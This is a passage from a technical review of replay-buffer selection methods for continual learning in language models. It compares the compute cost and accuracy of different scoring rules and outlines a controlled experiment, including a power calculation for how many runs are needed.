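| Random | Almost nothing | 0% |
| Loss, or entropy with one-word answers | One prediction per new example | 33% |
| Key-part gain | Two predictions for each of ten examples per earlier task, plus GPT-4 calls | 5% |
| Replaying the highest-loss examples from 300 stored ones | A prediction for every stored example at every step | 160% |
| Reducible loss with a newly trained reference | A second training run and two predictions per example | 170% |
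| Mutual information | Ten predictions per example with dropout on | 330% |
| Gradient match | Gradients for every example at four checkpoints | 400% |

Key-part gain appears to need little compute here because it scores only a sample from each earlier task, but the compute it needs grows with the number of tasks. Storing by loss takes a smaller share of the total compute if the model trains on each task several times, because the examples need scoring only once.

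A developer could use the same computation for more random replay. Moving from a 1:4 to a 1:2 replay ratio adds computation equal to 25% of a training pass over the new data, compared with 33% for scoring by loss. In Hazard and colleagues' tests with a 300-place buffer, the higher ratio raised the balanced random buffer's accuracy from 72.3% to 73.4%, while ranking by loss at the original ratio reached 73.0%. Averaging the weights takes almost no extra computation and raised the random buffer's accuracy to 73.8%. Combining all three methods gave the best result in this series, 76.1%.

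### The missing comparison

No published study appears to test predictive entropy, loss and information gain in one language-model buffer with equal quotas. Mok and colleagues compared entropy with random storage, and Hazard and colleagues compared loss with random storage. A comparison of key-part gain with entropy by He and colleagues had no random control. Yan and colleagues came closest, testing random, loss and gradient rules with and without quotas, but they trained the model in a single stage.

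A fair test would compare buffers that differ only in how their examples were ranked. It would keep the buffer size and each task's number of places the same, score and store examples at the same point in training, and draw from every buffer at random and at the same ratio. Two random controls would be useful, one with the same amount of replay and one with extra replay to match the computation spent on scoring.

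All the scores should cover the same tokens. If one rule scored only the answer and another scored the whole text, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the text it covers. Classification tasks would also need a version with class quotas, since ranking by loss on the label may leave out whole classes. The test should include tasks with long answers, where length can distort the scores, and tasks with a known share of wrong labels. It should also use at least one small and one large buffer, because the advantage of ranking by loss changed with buffer size.

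The number of runs matters just as much. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ points between two rules 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs each rule needs is about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With the 2.3 points that Araujo and colleagues reported for reservoir sampling, detecting a one-point lead would take about 83 runs per rule. Pairing the runs, so that every rule faces the same task orders and random seeds, could reduce this a lot. If the difference between paired runs had a standard deviation of one point, eight pairs would be enough. But pairing doesn't always remove so much variation. In one of Yan and colleagues' pools, the gradient rule's lead over random selection ranged from 0.8 to 9.8 points across the eight initialisations.

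The test would take a modest amount of compute. Yan and colleagues trained and evaluated 288 versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in about 104 GPU-hours, training each for 192 steps. A sequence of fifteen tasks with 1,000 examples each takes about 240 steps, and T5-large is much smaller than their model.
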